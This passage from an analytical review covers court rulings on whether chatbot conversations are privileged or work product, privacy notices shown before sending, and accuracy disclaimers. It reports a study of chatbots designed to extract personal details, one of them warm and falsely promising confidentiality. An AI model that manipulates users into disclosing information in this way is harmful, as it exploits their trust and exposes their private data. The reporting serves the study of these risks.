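Curl, a law student, and Kshirsagar, who directs a technology policy clinic at Princeton, accept the result but reject this use of the policy. In *AI and Privilege After United States v. Heppner* (2026), they argue that Rakoff should have stopped once he found that Heppner was not communicating with a lawyer. Google Workspace, Microsoft 365 and many legal technology services have terms similar to Anthropic's, and lawyers and clients routinely keep privileged documents on them. Storing a document there does not waive privilege if the service supports legal work and the vendor takes reasonable steps to keep it confidential. If the terms alone could destroy confidentiality, a client might lose protection for a letter to a lawyer by drafting it online.

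They also cite courts that looked at what users expected. New Jersey's Supreme Court held that an employee who opened personal email on a work computer kept her attorney-client privilege despite the employer's monitoring policy. In 2024 the federal appeals court that covers New York held that Google's terms of service did not extinguish a defendant's reasonable expectation of privacy in his emails as against the government. The second case did not concern privilege, which courts construe narrowly because it keeps relevant evidence out of a trial, so it is only an analogy. Still, it is hard to see why the same kind of small print should count as so much better notice for a chatbot than for an email account.

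One answer to the email comparison is that an email to a lawyer only passes through Google, whereas Heppner was writing to Claude, which replied. The NDNY Federal Court Bar Association's *Gen AI Functions as an Interlocutor* defends the ruling by treating a chatbot as a partner in conversation. Bloomberg Law's *Groundbreaking AI Privilege Opinion Offers Roadmap for Counsel* calls the holding unremarkable because Heppner's chats deserved no more privilege than a Google search. Curl and Kshirsagar largely agree. A defendant who asked a knowledgeable friend for advice would have no privilege either.

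They nonetheless think Rakoff was inconsistent. He treated Claude as software when he denied that it could have a professional relationship with Heppner, but as a third party when he considered what Heppner had confided in it. A company can run a chatbot and a document service on the same system with the same safeguards, so they see no reason for confidentiality to depend on whether the software replies.

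The defence works on Heppner's facts because no lawyer took part in the chats. It does less to justify a rule based on the privacy policy, because that rule could also apply to a defendant who uses an AI translator to talk to a lawyer. Curl and Kshirsagar put the hourly price of a human legal interpreter at $50 to $150 and of a forensic accountant at $300 to $500. Under a privacy-policy rule, clients who use a cheap AI tool for the same task may lose the privilege that clients who can pay for these professionals keep.

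### How other courts have ruled

Judges in civil cases have mostly been more protective, but they have relied on the work product doctrine rather than attorney-client privilege. According to an article in The Texas Lawbook, courts are deciding both whether AI-assisted material is work product and whether sharing it with an AI platform waives the protection. Rakoff found that Heppner's documents weren't work product, so he did not need to decide whether sharing them waived protection.

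Sharing a privileged communication with an outsider generally waives attorney-client privilege. Work product protection usually survives disclosure unless the material goes to an adversary or becomes much more likely to reach one. A privacy policy that allows training on chats does little to increase the chance that an adversary will get them. A clause on disclosure to the government might matter more in a criminal case, where the government is the adversary.

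On the day of Rakoff's hearing, a magistrate judge in Michigan refused to make a plaintiff without a lawyer hand over material from her use of AI tools. The judge, Patti (2026), reasoned in *Warner v. Gilbarco, Inc.* that ChatGPT and its rivals are "tools, not persons", even though people may be running them in the background. Patti did not examine any provider's privacy policy. Paul, Weiss' *Federal Courts Reach Different Outcomes on Whether AI-Generated Materials Warrant Work Product Protection* compares the ruling with *Heppner* and concludes that the relevance of a platform's terms remains unsettled.

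A magistrate judge in Colorado addressed users' expectations more directly in *Morgan v. V2X, Inc.*, a discrimination suit that Archie Morgan was pursuing without a lawyer. Dominguez Braswell (2026) accepted that ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini collect user data for training and other purposes, but denied that this ends all expectation of privacy. The judge reasoned that nearly all electronic communication passes through some company's systems, and that people don't give up all confidentiality by using Gmail. The case for privacy was arguably stronger for chatbots than for email, the judge thought, because companies design many of them to engage users, simulate empathy and invite candid disclosure. The order cites research by King and colleagues, who noted that the conversational form leads people to reveal more than they would to a search engine.

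Judge Rakoff inferred from the privacy policy how much confidentiality users could expect, while Judge Dominguez Braswell, in Colorado, inferred it from how the product interacts with them. Under her reasoning, a company that designs a chatbot to encourage users to confide in it can't easily use small print to make their expectation of confidentiality unreasonable.

Dominguez Braswell still gave weight to the providers' terms when another party's confidential information was involved. The judge ordered Morgan to name any AI tool he had put V2X's confidential information into, and barred both sides from putting such information into an AI service without certain contractual safeguards. She acknowledged that this restriction would exclude most, if not all, cheap mainstream tools and put people without lawyers at a disadvantage.

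Two state courts followed on 3 and 4 June 2026, according to Spencer Fane's *Courts Begin Shielding AI Prompts and Outputs From Discovery*. In Tate Group Automotive v. Legacy Automotive Capital, the Texas Business Court ruled on a company representative's ChatGPT conversations after the judge had read them privately. Foley & Lardner's *Texas Business Court Weighs In on Discoverability of AI Prompts* (2026) describes the decision as an express break with Heppner. The next day, in *Assini v Hayward* (Fischer, 2026), a judge in Nassau County, New York, found the reasoning in Morgan persuasive and quashed a subpoena sent directly to OpenAI for a defendant's prompts, uploads and answers.

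| Case, all 2026 | Who used the AI tool | Result | Treatment of data sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heppner, February | Criminal defendant with lawyers | No protection | Privacy policy defeated confidentiality |
| Warner, February | Plaintiff without a lawyer | Protected as work product | No policy examined, no waiver found |
| Morgan, March | Plaintiff without a lawyer | Protected, but he had to name the tool | Data collection did not end all expectation of privacy |
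| Tate, June | Company representative | Most chats protected | Use of ChatGPT was not a waiver |
| Assini, June | Defendant without a lawyer | Subpoena to OpenAI quashed | Followed Morgan |

Baker Donelson's *Are Your AI Chats Discoverable?* counts at least eight opinions in about four months, all from trial-level judges and none yet reviewed on appeal. The judge in Tym v. Cerno adopted Morgan's reasoning "at this time and for this case only". The firm sees a pattern in which rulings vary with whether the user was acting as their own advocate, and Heppner was not.

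These decisions don't help most people who confide in a chatbot. Curl and Kshirsagar point out that work product covers only material prepared for litigation. Someone who asks about a lease, a tax return or panic attacks is usually not preparing for a lawsuit.

### What the providers' terms allow

Like Anthropic's terms, OpenAI's allow training on chats and disclosure to government authorities, the points that mattered to Rakoff. These clauses permit such uses without specifying how often they occur, so someone who reads that Anthropic may disclose data in connection with disputes can't tell whether this happens twice a year or every day.

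Business customers may be able to get stricter contracts. Under the Morgan order, either side could give confidential information to a provider only if the provider agreed not to store or use the inputs to train or improve its model, not to disclose them except where the service required it, and to delete them on request. Rakoff's ruling concerned the publicly available version of Claude. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) lists a non-public tool and another provider's privacy policy among the matters he left open.

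A privacy policy may also leave users unsure who will actually see their chats. In September 2026 two ChatGPT users filed a proposed class action accusing OpenAI of misleading them about privacy. They allege that workers at outside companies review millions of conversations without users' consent, according to Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*. The allegation may fail, but it raises a different concern from Heppner's, since a person might accept that a court could order a chat's release and still object to a contractor reading it.

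A company also cannot guarantee secrecy by resisting disclosure. In December 2026, a federal judge in California ordered the release of ChatGPT conversations involving the person who killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. Owen (2026) reports in *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* that OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, had fought to keep the logs secret in lawsuits that victims, families and the provincial government brought against them.

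### What users believe about their chats

Some of Kwesi and colleagues' interviewees expected a chatbot to keep what they said confidential, as a therapist would, or expected HIPAA, the main US health privacy law, to protect it. HIPAA applies to doctors, hospitals, insurers and the firms that work for them, and generally does not cover what someone tells a general-purpose chatbot. Interviews with 21 people can show that the belief exists and the reasoning behind it, but not how common it is.

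Court records contain similar misunderstandings. Baker Donelson describes Jones v. Delta Air Lines, in which a plaintiff without a lawyer kept ChatGPT open while the other side questioned her under oath. Asked whether she was feeding it the questions, she invoked attorney-client privilege, and the court reminded her that the privilege requires an attorney. *Kansas court says an AI agent's folder access was submission under a protective order* (Robinson, 2026) describes a December 2026 decision about a trademark defendant who had given an AI agent access to a folder of Airbnb's confidential files. The defendant argued that he had uploaded nothing because the files stayed on his own drive, but the judge found that he had violated a court order that contained a clause on AI. Litigants have reasons to claim convenient beliefs, so these cases are weaker evidence than interviews. But they suggest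 that even a notice written for a particular case can leave room for argument over what counts as sharing.

In a survey experiment with 300 ChatGPT users, most rated chats as sensitive and doubted that the chats would stay private, yet many had shared health or financial matters. If people already doubt that a chat is private, a false belief in confidentiality can't be the whole reason they share.

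Lack of alternatives could explain some of it. A person who can't afford a therapist or lawyer may accept imperfect privacy in exchange for immediate help. Morgan, for instance, had no lawyer, and the judge doubted that people in his position could afford the more secure AI accounts. The kind of resignation that Turow and colleagues found among internet users would produce the same behaviour. Heppner did have an alternative, because he was already paying lawyers whose conversations with him were privileged. The opinion does not record what he believed about Claude.

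The survey answers could also reflect a narrower false belief. People may doubt that their chats will stay private but imagine only that a company will use them to improve its model or choose an advertisement, not that a prosecutor or a former spouse's lawyer could read their exact words. Some may also have become doubtful only after sharing. The survey asked about past sharing and present doubts, so it doesn't show which came first.

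Both explanations probably apply, to different people. The interviewees had sought mental health support, where a warm reply can lead people to think the chatbot has a therapist's duties, while the survey covered ChatGPT users more generally. One clear sentence about HIPAA could correct a mistaken belief, but someone who knows the risk and has nowhere else to go would gain more from affordable help where the law protects what they say. Another warning might worry them without giving them a way to reduce the risk.

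### Legal risk without information

Rakoff's phrase "on notice" describes users' legal position, not necessarily what they know. According to another article in The Texas Lawbook, most users of consumer AI tools have never read the terms that Heppner makes legally consequential. If Claude's users open the privacy policy as rarely as online shoppers opened software licences in the study by Bakos and colleagues, one or two in a thousand would learn about its disclosure clauses, but the court's reasoning would apply to all thousand. The true share of readers may well be higher, but it would have to be far higher for the policy to count as a way of informing users.

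Companies also have an incentive to reserve broad rights over chats, because doing so gives them flexibility and has little downside if few customers read the clause. Under Rakoff's reasoning, that clause weakens a user's claim to confidentiality even if the company never exercises those rights. The user may not learn of this effect until an opponent quotes the clause. By then, the chatbot may have answered hundreds of personal questions without mentioning it.

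A more prominent notice would help some users, but a short one would be hard to write accurately. "Your chats can be used against you in court" would have helped Heppner, but it could have scared Warner away from the tool she was using to prepare her own case, and the court in her case later protected that work. Whether a chat is protected can depend on the court, the purpose of the chat and whether the user has a lawyer, and the provider may know none of these when the user starts typing.

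Changing the terms would avoid some of these difficulties. If a provider promised by contract not to train on chats about legal matters or voluntarily share them with outsiders, the promise would protect even users who never read it. It could also strengthen their claim to confidentiality in a court that followed Rakoff's reasoning. But the chats still wouldn't be with a lawyer, and a court could still order their disclosure.

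For now, lawyers do much of the explaining. Baker Donelson advises people to use AI tools under a lawyer's direction and to choose services whose contracts rule out training on users' data or disclosing it. Curl and Kshirsagar want bar associations to make advising clients on these tools part of a lawyer's duties. Both proposals would reach people who already have a lawyer, as Heppner did, but would miss many who turn to a chatbot because they don't have one.

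## Privacy warnings shown before a message is sent

A just-in-time privacy notice appears while the text is still in the input box, when the user can delete a name, disguise it or decide not to send the message. A user who first learns from an opponent's lawyer that a chat wasn't confidential no longer has those options. Researchers have built several of these notices for chatbots, and in small studies people used them. It is less clear whether people would keep using them, or whether removing names protects someone who wants to talk about a marriage or an illness.

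### A panel that intercepts personal details

Hadi Nezhad, Castro and Arroyo (2026), in *Understanding Users' Privacy Reasoning and Behaviors During Chatbot Use*, tested a privacy panel on ten computer science students who used a simulated ChatGPT. When a student clicked send, software in the browser checked the message for names, email addresses, phone numbers, physical addresses, Social Security numbers and dates of birth. If it found any, a panel opened beside the conversation and listed them before the message went to the language model.

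Students could retract a detail, replacing it with a label such as "phone number", or swap it for a fake one, such as Arron for Cameron. They could also shorten an address to the state and ZIP code, or a birth date to the year. The panel had shortcuts to two ChatGPT settings, one that stops the company from training on the user's content and one that turns off the chatbot's memory. Students could also ignore these options and send the message unchanged.

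In two video sessions one to four days apart, each student did two sets of office-style tasks, such as summarising emails, sorting customer complaints and searching a lease. The materials contained personal details that the students were encouraged to treat as real. Nobody told them that the study was about privacy. The panel appeared only in the second session.

In the first session, eight of the ten students showed no sign of thinking about privacy. Another cut the "from" and "to" lines out of some emails but later stopped, and the last barely used the chatbot. None of the ten disguised a detail or looked for the privacy settings. In the second session, three students used the panel to disguise everything it flagged, five chose which items to disguise, and two sent the flagged details unchanged. After seeing the panel, four students also began to cut details by hand before clicking send.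 Five used at least one of the two settings.

Many of their choices suited the task. One student generalised addresses instead of removing them, because the chatbot might need them to estimate travel times. Another retracted dates of birth after deciding that a question about a car lease didn't depend on them. Other choices rested on doubtful assumptions. A student who had left their name off an insurance document thought the rest was safe to share. Another turned off training and memory and then stopped disguising details, reasoning that the company would lose a lot of money if it broke its promise not to train on them. A court could still order the company to hand over the chats, even if it kept that promise.

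A third student said of model training, "I would opt out of this," but left it on after reading ChatGPT's description of the setting. According to Hadi Nezhad and colleagues, the description emphasises the benefits of sharing and doesn't immediately mention any privacy risk. A notice can lead people to a setting, but they may then decide against opting out because of how the company describes it.

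By design, the panel did not list health or financial details, and a note at the bottom warned that the list might be incomplete. Only one student looked for omitted details. Four others noticed or suspected omissions, such as a bank account number, but did nothing about them. The researchers interpret this as reliance on the technology. They may be right, but the same four had not tried to protect anything in the first session either, so there is no sign that the panel made them more careless.

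### How much ten students can show

The ten students were not a random sample. They studied computer science, had answered a poster and received $70 each, and they shared their screens with a researcher while thinking aloud. Even if the sample had been random, eight out of ten using the panel would be compatible with anything from about 44% to 97% of all such students using it.

A bigger problem is that the panel always appeared in the second session, so practice or a growing suspicion about the study's purpose could explain some of the change. The panel could also recognise every name and number in the materials that belonged to the six types, whereas a commercial product would miss some and flag harmless ones. Two sessions are too few to show whether people would start to ignore the panel, as they ignore security warnings after a few days.

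The panel also changed two things at once by pointing out the details and making them easy to disguise. One student said they wouldn't normally bother disguising them, but clicking a button was easier. The convenience may have mattered more to that student than the information, in which case a warning without the buttons would have less effect.

*Investigating In-Context Privacy Learning by Integrating User-Facing Privacy Tools into Conversational Agents* (Hadi Nezhad, Castro and Arroyo, 2026) reports how the same ten students answered questions about privacy at least a week before the sessions and again at least a week after them. Beforehand, all ten said they could protect sensitive information by leaving it out, and only three mentioned masking individual details. Afterwards, all ten described masking. Masking is more useful than general caution because someone who knows how to mask a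 name can still ask the question. However, the number of students who mentioned opting out of training fell from two to one. The answers also show only what the students remembered, not what they did in their own chats.

### Other tools and a randomised test

A browser extension can do a similar job without the chatbot company's cooperation. *Rescriber* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes one that highlights personal details in a ChatGPT message and offers to replace each with a placeholder or something vaguer, such as "near Central Park" for a street address. It then puts the original details back into the reply on the user's screen. Twelve people tried it and were satisfied with the answer in 84% of their attempts. A language model rated these answers about equal to answers to the unedited messages, except in a data analysis task where the placeholders caused problems.

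The twelve participants tried two versions of Rescriber, one using a small model that can run on a personal computer and the other using OpenAI's much larger GPT-4o. The larger model helped people remove about twice as many details per message (8.0 versus 4.1), but their ratings of the two versions did not differ significantly. With so few people, a real difference in ratings could easily go undetected, but the result suggests that users can't readily tell how well a privacy tool is protecting them. The smaller model has the advantage of checking a message without first sending it to another company.

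Zhou and colleagues had no comparison group, and their participants watched a demonstration of the tool before using it. Many avoided testing it on their most private conversations because the session was recorded. Hadi Nezhad and colleagues mention two related tools. Casper replaces identifying details automatically, and CLEAR summarises the relevant parts of the privacy policy and describes what could go wrong. Automatic replacement saves effort but may remove something the answer depends on.

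*Disclose with Care* (Li, Xiao and Li, 2026), a larger study, randomly assigned 188 people to three groups and had them talk to an interview chatbot about using AI in job applications. Participants could edit their messages only after the conversation, not before sending them. One group submitted the transcript unchanged, a second could edit it freely first, and a third could edit it with software that flagged personal details and offered replacements.

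| | No editing | Free editing | Editing with flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 66 | 62 | 60 |
| Personal details per message in the final transcript | 0.247 | 0.259 | 0.107 |
| Change in personal details after editing | none possible | up 2.6% | down 41.2% |

People who edited without help mostly fixed typing errors or added explanations, and only about a fifth of their edits removed personal details. A chance to edit therefore did little to remove such details unless software pointed them out. The answers were about equally clear and relevant in all three groups. The quarter of the flagged group who had revealed the most details removed the smallest share, 36%, compared with 62% for the quarter who had revealed the fewest.

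This is good evidence that specific flags with easy replacements work better than an invitation to be careful. Like the student study, it doesn't separate the effect of the flags from the effect of the replacements. The interviewees were protecting themselves from researchers who would read the transcript. By the time they edited it, the language model had already processed everything they typed, so the same tool would come too late for someone worried about the chatbot company.

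*Safety Nudges* (2026) tested real-time warnings about a broader set of chatbot risks during people's own use. All participants used chatbots first without warnings and then with them, so other changes between the two weeks could account for the results. The study design also couldn't fully separate greater trust in the chatbot from feeling safer because warnings were present. This distinction matters because users might take the absence of a warning as a sign that a message is safe. The researchers recommend fewer, more consequential warnings and note that an outside service that checks chats for risks creates its own privacy risk.

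### What remains after the names are gone

Masking works best for details that the task doesn't need, such as a colleague's phone number at the bottom of an email. In a conversation about depression, the sensitive details are often the subject. In *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs*, Wang, Keedy and colleagues (2026) estimated how much such a conversation reveals about the user. They took 240 profiles from a US health survey, had one language model play each person in a chat with a second model, and used a third to infer the person's characteristics from the text.

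It could infer 33% to 41% of each profile, which covered 21 characteristics such as age, occupation, medication and severity of depression. Its first guesses were right 76.5% of the time. All but one of the 240 conversations revealed at least one sensitive fact about mental health, even though the simulated users were told to treat personal information as private. Real people may reveal more or less than a model playing them, although the simulated chats revealed about as much as real counselling transcripts did. A panel that looks for names and phone numbers would miss most of this information.

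Masking a name also doesn't hide who wrote the message if the user is logged in. In a story about a family quarrel, for example, it protects the sister better than the user telling it. Bradley Heppner, whose chats the FBI found in his home, would have gained little from replacing his name with a placeholder.

### How a chatbot's manner affects what people reveal

A privacy notice also has to counteract aspects of the conversation that encourage disclosure. *Incorporating Different Verbal Cues to Improve Text-Based Computer-Delivered Health Messaging* (2024) reviews earlier experiments in which people disclosed more when a chatbot asked questions one at a time, made small talk or revealed something about itself. In another experiment, people told a chatbot more than they told a human because they believed a machine would handle the information more securely.

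Zhan, Carrillo and colleagues (2025), in *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information*, randomly assigned 502 people to chatbots with four different styles. One acted as an ordinary assistant. The other three sought personal information. Of these, one asked bluntly, one offered help first, and one was warm and sympathetic and assured users of confidentiality.

The blunt, help-first and warm chatbots all collected more information than the ordinary assistant. The blunt and help-first chatbots collected the most, but people found them intrusive and more often reported giving them false or incomplete details. People trusted the warm chatbot about as much as the ordinary assistant and reported lying to it about as rarely.

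Some of the difference between the warm chatbot and the ordinary one must come from the questions, since the ordinary one rarely asked for personal details. The effect of tone is clearer among the three chatbots that did ask, because they asked about equally often. Among these, warmth made people less uneasy and more truthful, but it did not make them reveal more. Unease led some other participants to invent a name or give only a continent, so a warm manner can remove the discomfort that would otherwise make people protect themselves. The experiment can't show how much the promise of confidentiality contributed, because that promise was only one part of the warm style.

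Cox, Jacobsen and van Berkel (2025), in *The Impact of a Chatbot's Ephemerality-Framing on Self-Disclosure Perceptions*, looked more directly at what a chatbot says about its memory. In their study, 127 people talked on two days to a chatbot that called itself either a "friendly stranger" who would forget the conversation or a "friendly companion" who would remember it. One conversation was about loneliness and the other about hobbies. When loneliness came first, people were more comfortable with the stranger, rating their comfort at about 5.9 on a seven-point scale, compared with 5.2 for the companion. When hobbies came first, the difference in comfort disappeared and people enjoyed the companion more.

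The length of people's answers and their self-reported honesty did not differ significantly between the two chatbots. So the promise to forget had a clearer effect on how people felt about confiding than on what they confided, at least in paid conversations that lasted about four minutes. However, some people who talked to the companion said they had kept their answers vague or left out names.

### Protection depends on what companies offer

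Users who want more privacy than a panel provides depend on the settings the company offers. Several of the 18 people interviewed for *Engagement-Optimized Care* used temporary chats, found a service that didn't require an account, or chose Claude over ChatGPT because they thought its privacy terms were better. None of them could confirm what happened to their data afterwards.

Many of the interviewees also had few other sources of support. One had given up on therapy because it cost $200 and even a reduced rate was too expensive. The researchers conclude that these users lacked alternatives more than information, and disclosure requirements don't provide alternatives.

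*Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (2026) reports a survey in which more than 80% of users were concerned about how companies use their conversations, but roughly 60% didn't know whether their assistant trained on those conversations. Those who knew had adopted an average of 0.34 more protective tools, out of five that included temporary chats and deleting history. That was a stronger association than a full point of extra concern on a five-point scale. The survey doesn't prove that knowledge leads people to protect themselves, since they may learn about training while looking through the settings.

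The two findings are compatible because the survey counted how many of the available tools people used, while the interviews showed the limits of those tools. A warning that mentions a training opt-out may lead more users to switch it on, but a warning can't add a setting that prevents a chat from being used in court.

Users also have to understand privacy settings and trust that they work. In *The Impact of Security and Privacy Controls on Users' Emotional Engagement* (2026), 354 people who used chatbots for emotional support assessed nine privacy and security controls. They liked being able to delete conversations but doubted that the system would really delete them. They only partly understood what on-device processing or opting out of training would achieve. The study recommends describing such controls by what they do for the user, which would also suit a just-in-time notice. For example,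 "The company won't train on this chat, but it can still store it" is more useful than the name of a setting.

### An assistant that says the chat is not confidential

A panel that searches for phone numbers will not flag "I've started drinking before work", but the assistant can recognise that the conversation has become sensitive. Before asking anything further, it could mention that the chat doesn't have the confidentiality of a conversation with a doctor. This reminder would reach people who never open a policy or settings page.

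A truthful privacy warning would have to reflect how the company runs that particular assistant. A language model can't inspect the systems that store its conversations. Its answers about them come either from its training text, which may be out of date, or from information that the operator (the business running the service) supplies with the conversation.

| What the assistant might say | What it would need to know |
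|---|---|
| "I won't remember this." | Whether anyone keeps a copy that the assistant can't see, and for how long |
| "This won't be used for training." | The user's current setting and the terms for that kind of account |
| "Nobody reads these chats." | Whether staff, contractors or safety reviewers can open them |
| "Only you can see this." | Who operates the service, and whether an employer or app developer keeps its own log |
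| "This is confidential." | All of the above, and whether the law protects the chat from a court order |

A claim that a chatbot will not retain conversations can easily mislead users. Cox and colleagues told participants this, but logged every message to fix technical problems and count words. They did not read the messages, and an ethics board had approved the study. Still, participants could not tell from inside the chat that their messages were being logged, and people who confide in a commercial chatbot could not tell either.

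A fixed warning could also understate how private a chat is. The same model might run in a consumer app, in an employer's software, in a clinic's service covered by health privacy law, or entirely on the user's laptop. "This chat is not confidential" is a fair warning in the first two, but in the clinic it could frighten a patient away from a service that does protect them. Operators would have to give the assistant accurate privacy information and update it when the terms or the user's settings change. Without that information, the assistant could give a less helpful warning that is true almost everywhere, saying that it doesn't know who can read the chat and that the user shouldn't assume a therapist's or lawyer's confidentiality applies.

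Privacy warnings may do the most harm to people who need help and have nowhere else to get it. Someone about to describe an abusive partner may read a legal warning as a request to stop. For the participants in *Engagement-Optimized Care* who couldn't afford therapy, stopping might mean talking to nobody. In an emergency, the assistant should deal with the danger first, because a remark about data storage could delay a call for help. In other cases, a reminder would do less harm if it came before the most sensitive details and told the user what to do, such as leaving out names and the workplace but continuing to describe the problem.

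The reminder may also protect the company more than the user. Kwesi and colleagues argue that chatbot disclaimers serve as an "escape clause" for companies and fail to curb sensitive disclosure. They base this on interviews and did not compare disclosure with and without a disclaimer. But their concern applies here, since a company could cite the reminder in court while its assistant kept encouraging users, in a sympathetic tone, to share personal information.

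None of these experiments tested such a reminder. Li and colleagues kept warnings out of their interviews and left reminders during the conversation to future work, noting that these might have a chilling effect. The closest evidence comes from the comparison of the stranger and the companion, where telling people that the chatbot would remember made them less comfortable with a sensitive topic but did not significantly shorten their answers. A promise to remember someone in order to know them better is much gentler than a reminder that mentions courts, so a real reminder could have a larger effect.

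A trial of these warnings would need to measure which details people leave out and whether they still get the help they came for, as well as how much they disclose. If users who saw a warning typed 30% fewer personal details, they might have left out only their sister's name and employer, or also a symptom that should have sent them to a doctor.

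## Warnings that the assistant can make mistakes

Many assistants carry a standing notice about accuracy, though few warn people that a chat isn't confidential. The notice in ChatGPT's footer has read, "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info." Such a notice costs a company almost nothing and is true of every answer. In most experiments, it has had little effect on what people believe or do. Longer warnings can lower people's general trust in AI, but they haven't reliably made people better at rejecting wrong answers. Chatbots used to include medical disclaimers in some answers about health, but by 2025 these had almost vanished from several companies' models.

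### ChatGPT's footer under a misleading article

Spearing, Gile and colleagues tested the exact wording of ChatGPT's footer in *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking* (2025). They had ChatGPT write a one-sided case for trickle-down economics, the theory that tax cuts for companies and the rich eventually benefit everyone, and edited it into a 529-word article, as a propagandist might. They randomly assigned 603 American adults to six groups.

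| Group | What participants read | Trust in AI-generated information | Agreement with the article's position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | An unrelated article about a retiring radio host | No significant difference | Lower |
| Human author | The misleading article, credited to "Alex Kennedy" | Lower | No significant difference |
| ChatGPT | The same article, credited to ChatGPT | Baseline | Baseline |
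| Trust boost | 169 words on the strengths of AI, then the ChatGPT article | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Explanation | 174 words on why AI can be biased or wrong, then the ChatGPT article | Lower | No significant difference |
| Footer | The ChatGPT article, then ChatGPT's footer | No significant difference | No significant difference |

Participants rated their agreement with seven statements about trickle-down economics and eight about trusting AI-generated content, on scales from 0 to 10. The AI-generated article swayed people whether they thought a person or ChatGPT had written it, and neither the footer nor the longer explanation significantly weakened its influence. The explanation did lower people's trust in AI-generated text in general.

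The evidence that the footer has no effect is stronger for the article's influence on agreement than for trust. Spearing and colleagues calculated that the results on agreement were 5.78 times as likely if the footer had no effect as if it had one, a Bayes factor that counts as moderate evidence. For trust the Bayes factor was only 1.57, so the footer may have shifted trust a little. With about 100 people per group, the experiment had a good chance of detecting a difference of 0.4 standard deviations but could easily have missed a difference of 0.2.

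The setting also differed from a chat. Participants read a finished article, written with the now outdated GPT-3.5, and hadn't asked ChatGPT anything. They had no decision to make, so they had little reason to follow the footer's advice to check. But they probably paid more attention to the footer than most users do, since the survey kept each page on the screen for a minimum time and named the article's author in bold. If the footer has little effect even then, it is unlikely to have more effect on users who have stopped noticing it.

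Medical students seem to respond in much the same way. *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail* (Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu, 2026) reports a randomised trial with students who used ChatGPT to work out diagnoses. According to *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026), a review of research on how people handle false answers from AI, the warning did not measurably change how much the students followed ChatGPT's advice. These students were working on a task and had some relevant knowledge, which answers part of the objection to the article experiment.

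### Correcting the article itself

In a second experiment, with 620 people, Spearing and colleagues tested a correction instead of the footer. They had ChatGPT invent arguments for trickle-down economics, including fake experts and statistics, and based a new article on the seven most persuasive. After the article, one group read a 77-word correction stating that fact-checkers had found some of the arguments misleading and that the evidence was largely incorrect. It also summarised the main criticisms of the theory. Another group read a 301-word explanation of AI's limits before the article, and a third read both the explanation and the correction.

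The correction significantly reduced agreement with the article's position. The explanation again lowered trust in AI but didn't significantly reduce agreement. The difference in agreement between these two groups was small and not statistically significant, so the experiment doesn't show that correcting an article works better than explaining AI's weaknesses. Giving people both clearly worked best. Their agreement with the article's position was not significantly higher than that of people who had never seen its arguments.

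Spearing and colleagues suggest that readers of the explanation were suspicious but didn't know enough economics to find the flaws. The correction supplied some of that knowledge, although it didn't address the seven arguments individually. If they are right, a general warning would help most on subjects that people know moderately well, because they could think of objections once prompted. Experts would reject the false claims anyway, and beginners wouldn't know enough to object.

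A company can't easily turn this result into a notice. To attach a correction to a wrong answer, it would have to know the answer was wrong, and then it could fix the answer instead. Corrections are more practical for false claims that many people have already seen, such as a rumour an assistant repeated before its developer noticed.

### Instructions to be sceptical

Since Spearing and colleagues used only misleading articles, they couldn't measure whether a warning also discourages people from relying on accurate information. *Interacting with fallible AI* (Peters and Scharlau, 2025) could measure this because it mixed right and wrong advice. In four experiments, 131 people sorted images, first alone and then with advice that they believed came from an AI. Some sorted geometric shapes into two types according to hidden rules, and others judged whether pictures were photographs or AI-generated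 fakes.

The AI's advice was right about 90% of the time at first, then its accuracy fell in steps to 75%, 60% and 45% before returning to 90%. At the start, the researchers told one group that the AI was very good but could still make some errors, and that they should make use of it. They told the other group the same and added that human intuition was a useful guide to the AI's errors, and that participants should stay cautious and decide for themselves when to rely on it.

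The sceptical group accepted 44.2% of the wrong advice and 85.1% of the correct advice, compared with 46.0% and 85.9% in the other group. Neither difference was statistically significant. On a finer measure, which compared how well each person sorted the images with and without advice, the sceptical group gained slightly less from correct advice, and any protection against wrong advice was too small to distinguish from chance. Only one of the four experiments, the laboratory version of the shapes task, showed an overall benefit from the instruction.

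People noticed when the advice got worse. They reported less trust and more distrust, and these ratings did not recover when the advice improved again. Their performance did recover, which suggests that they went back to using the advice much as before. As in the article experiments, their behaviour did not match their stated trust.

This was a mild test of scepticism, because both groups had heard that the AI could make errors and the instruction came only once. Peters and Scharlau point to a 2024 experiment by Bo and colleagues in which a disclaimer that stayed on the screen did reduce overreliance. In a later experiment, *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson gave 400 people advice from a language model on logic problems from the US law school admission test and on numerical estimates. According to Blanchard and colleagues, a permanent disclaimer and two other interventions each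 reduced overreliance in at least some versions of the task, but generally failed to make people's reliance more appropriate. A permanent disclaimer may therefore reduce people's use of the assistant without improving how they use it.

### Why a warning on every answer can't single out the bad ones

One would expect these results from a warning that accompanies right and wrong answers alike. Take the earlier example of an assistant that gets 20 answers in 100 wrong. If all 100 carry a warning, a user who sees it knows that the answer has a 20% chance of being wrong, which they would have known anyway. Now suppose that the warning appears on 12 of the 20 wrong answers and only 8 of the 80 right ones. The user then learns something from whether an answer has a warning, because answers with one are wrong 60% of the time (12 in 20) and answers without one are wrong 10% of the time (8 in 80).

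Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the general form:

odds that an answer is wrong, given a warning = odds beforehand × (share of wrong answers with a warning ÷ share of right answers with a warning)

With a footer, both shares are 100% however large or bright the footer is, so the fraction is one and the odds stay at 1 to 4. With the selective warning, the fraction is 60% divided by 10%, or six, so the odds rise to 6 to 4.

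A constant warning can still correct someone who thinks the assistant never errs, though "can make mistakes" is true whether the assistant is wrong once in a thousand answers or every other time. It can also prompt people to use what they already know. For example, a nurse who is prompted to check a dose may recognise from training that it is ten times too high. The sceptical instruction in the image experiments was meant to work this way, but participants were not very good at the task themselves.

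The footer "Check important info" directs people to the answers where a mistake would do the most harm. But those answers aren't necessarily the most likely to be wrong, and the footer doesn't name a source to check them against.

### Doubting, checking and acting

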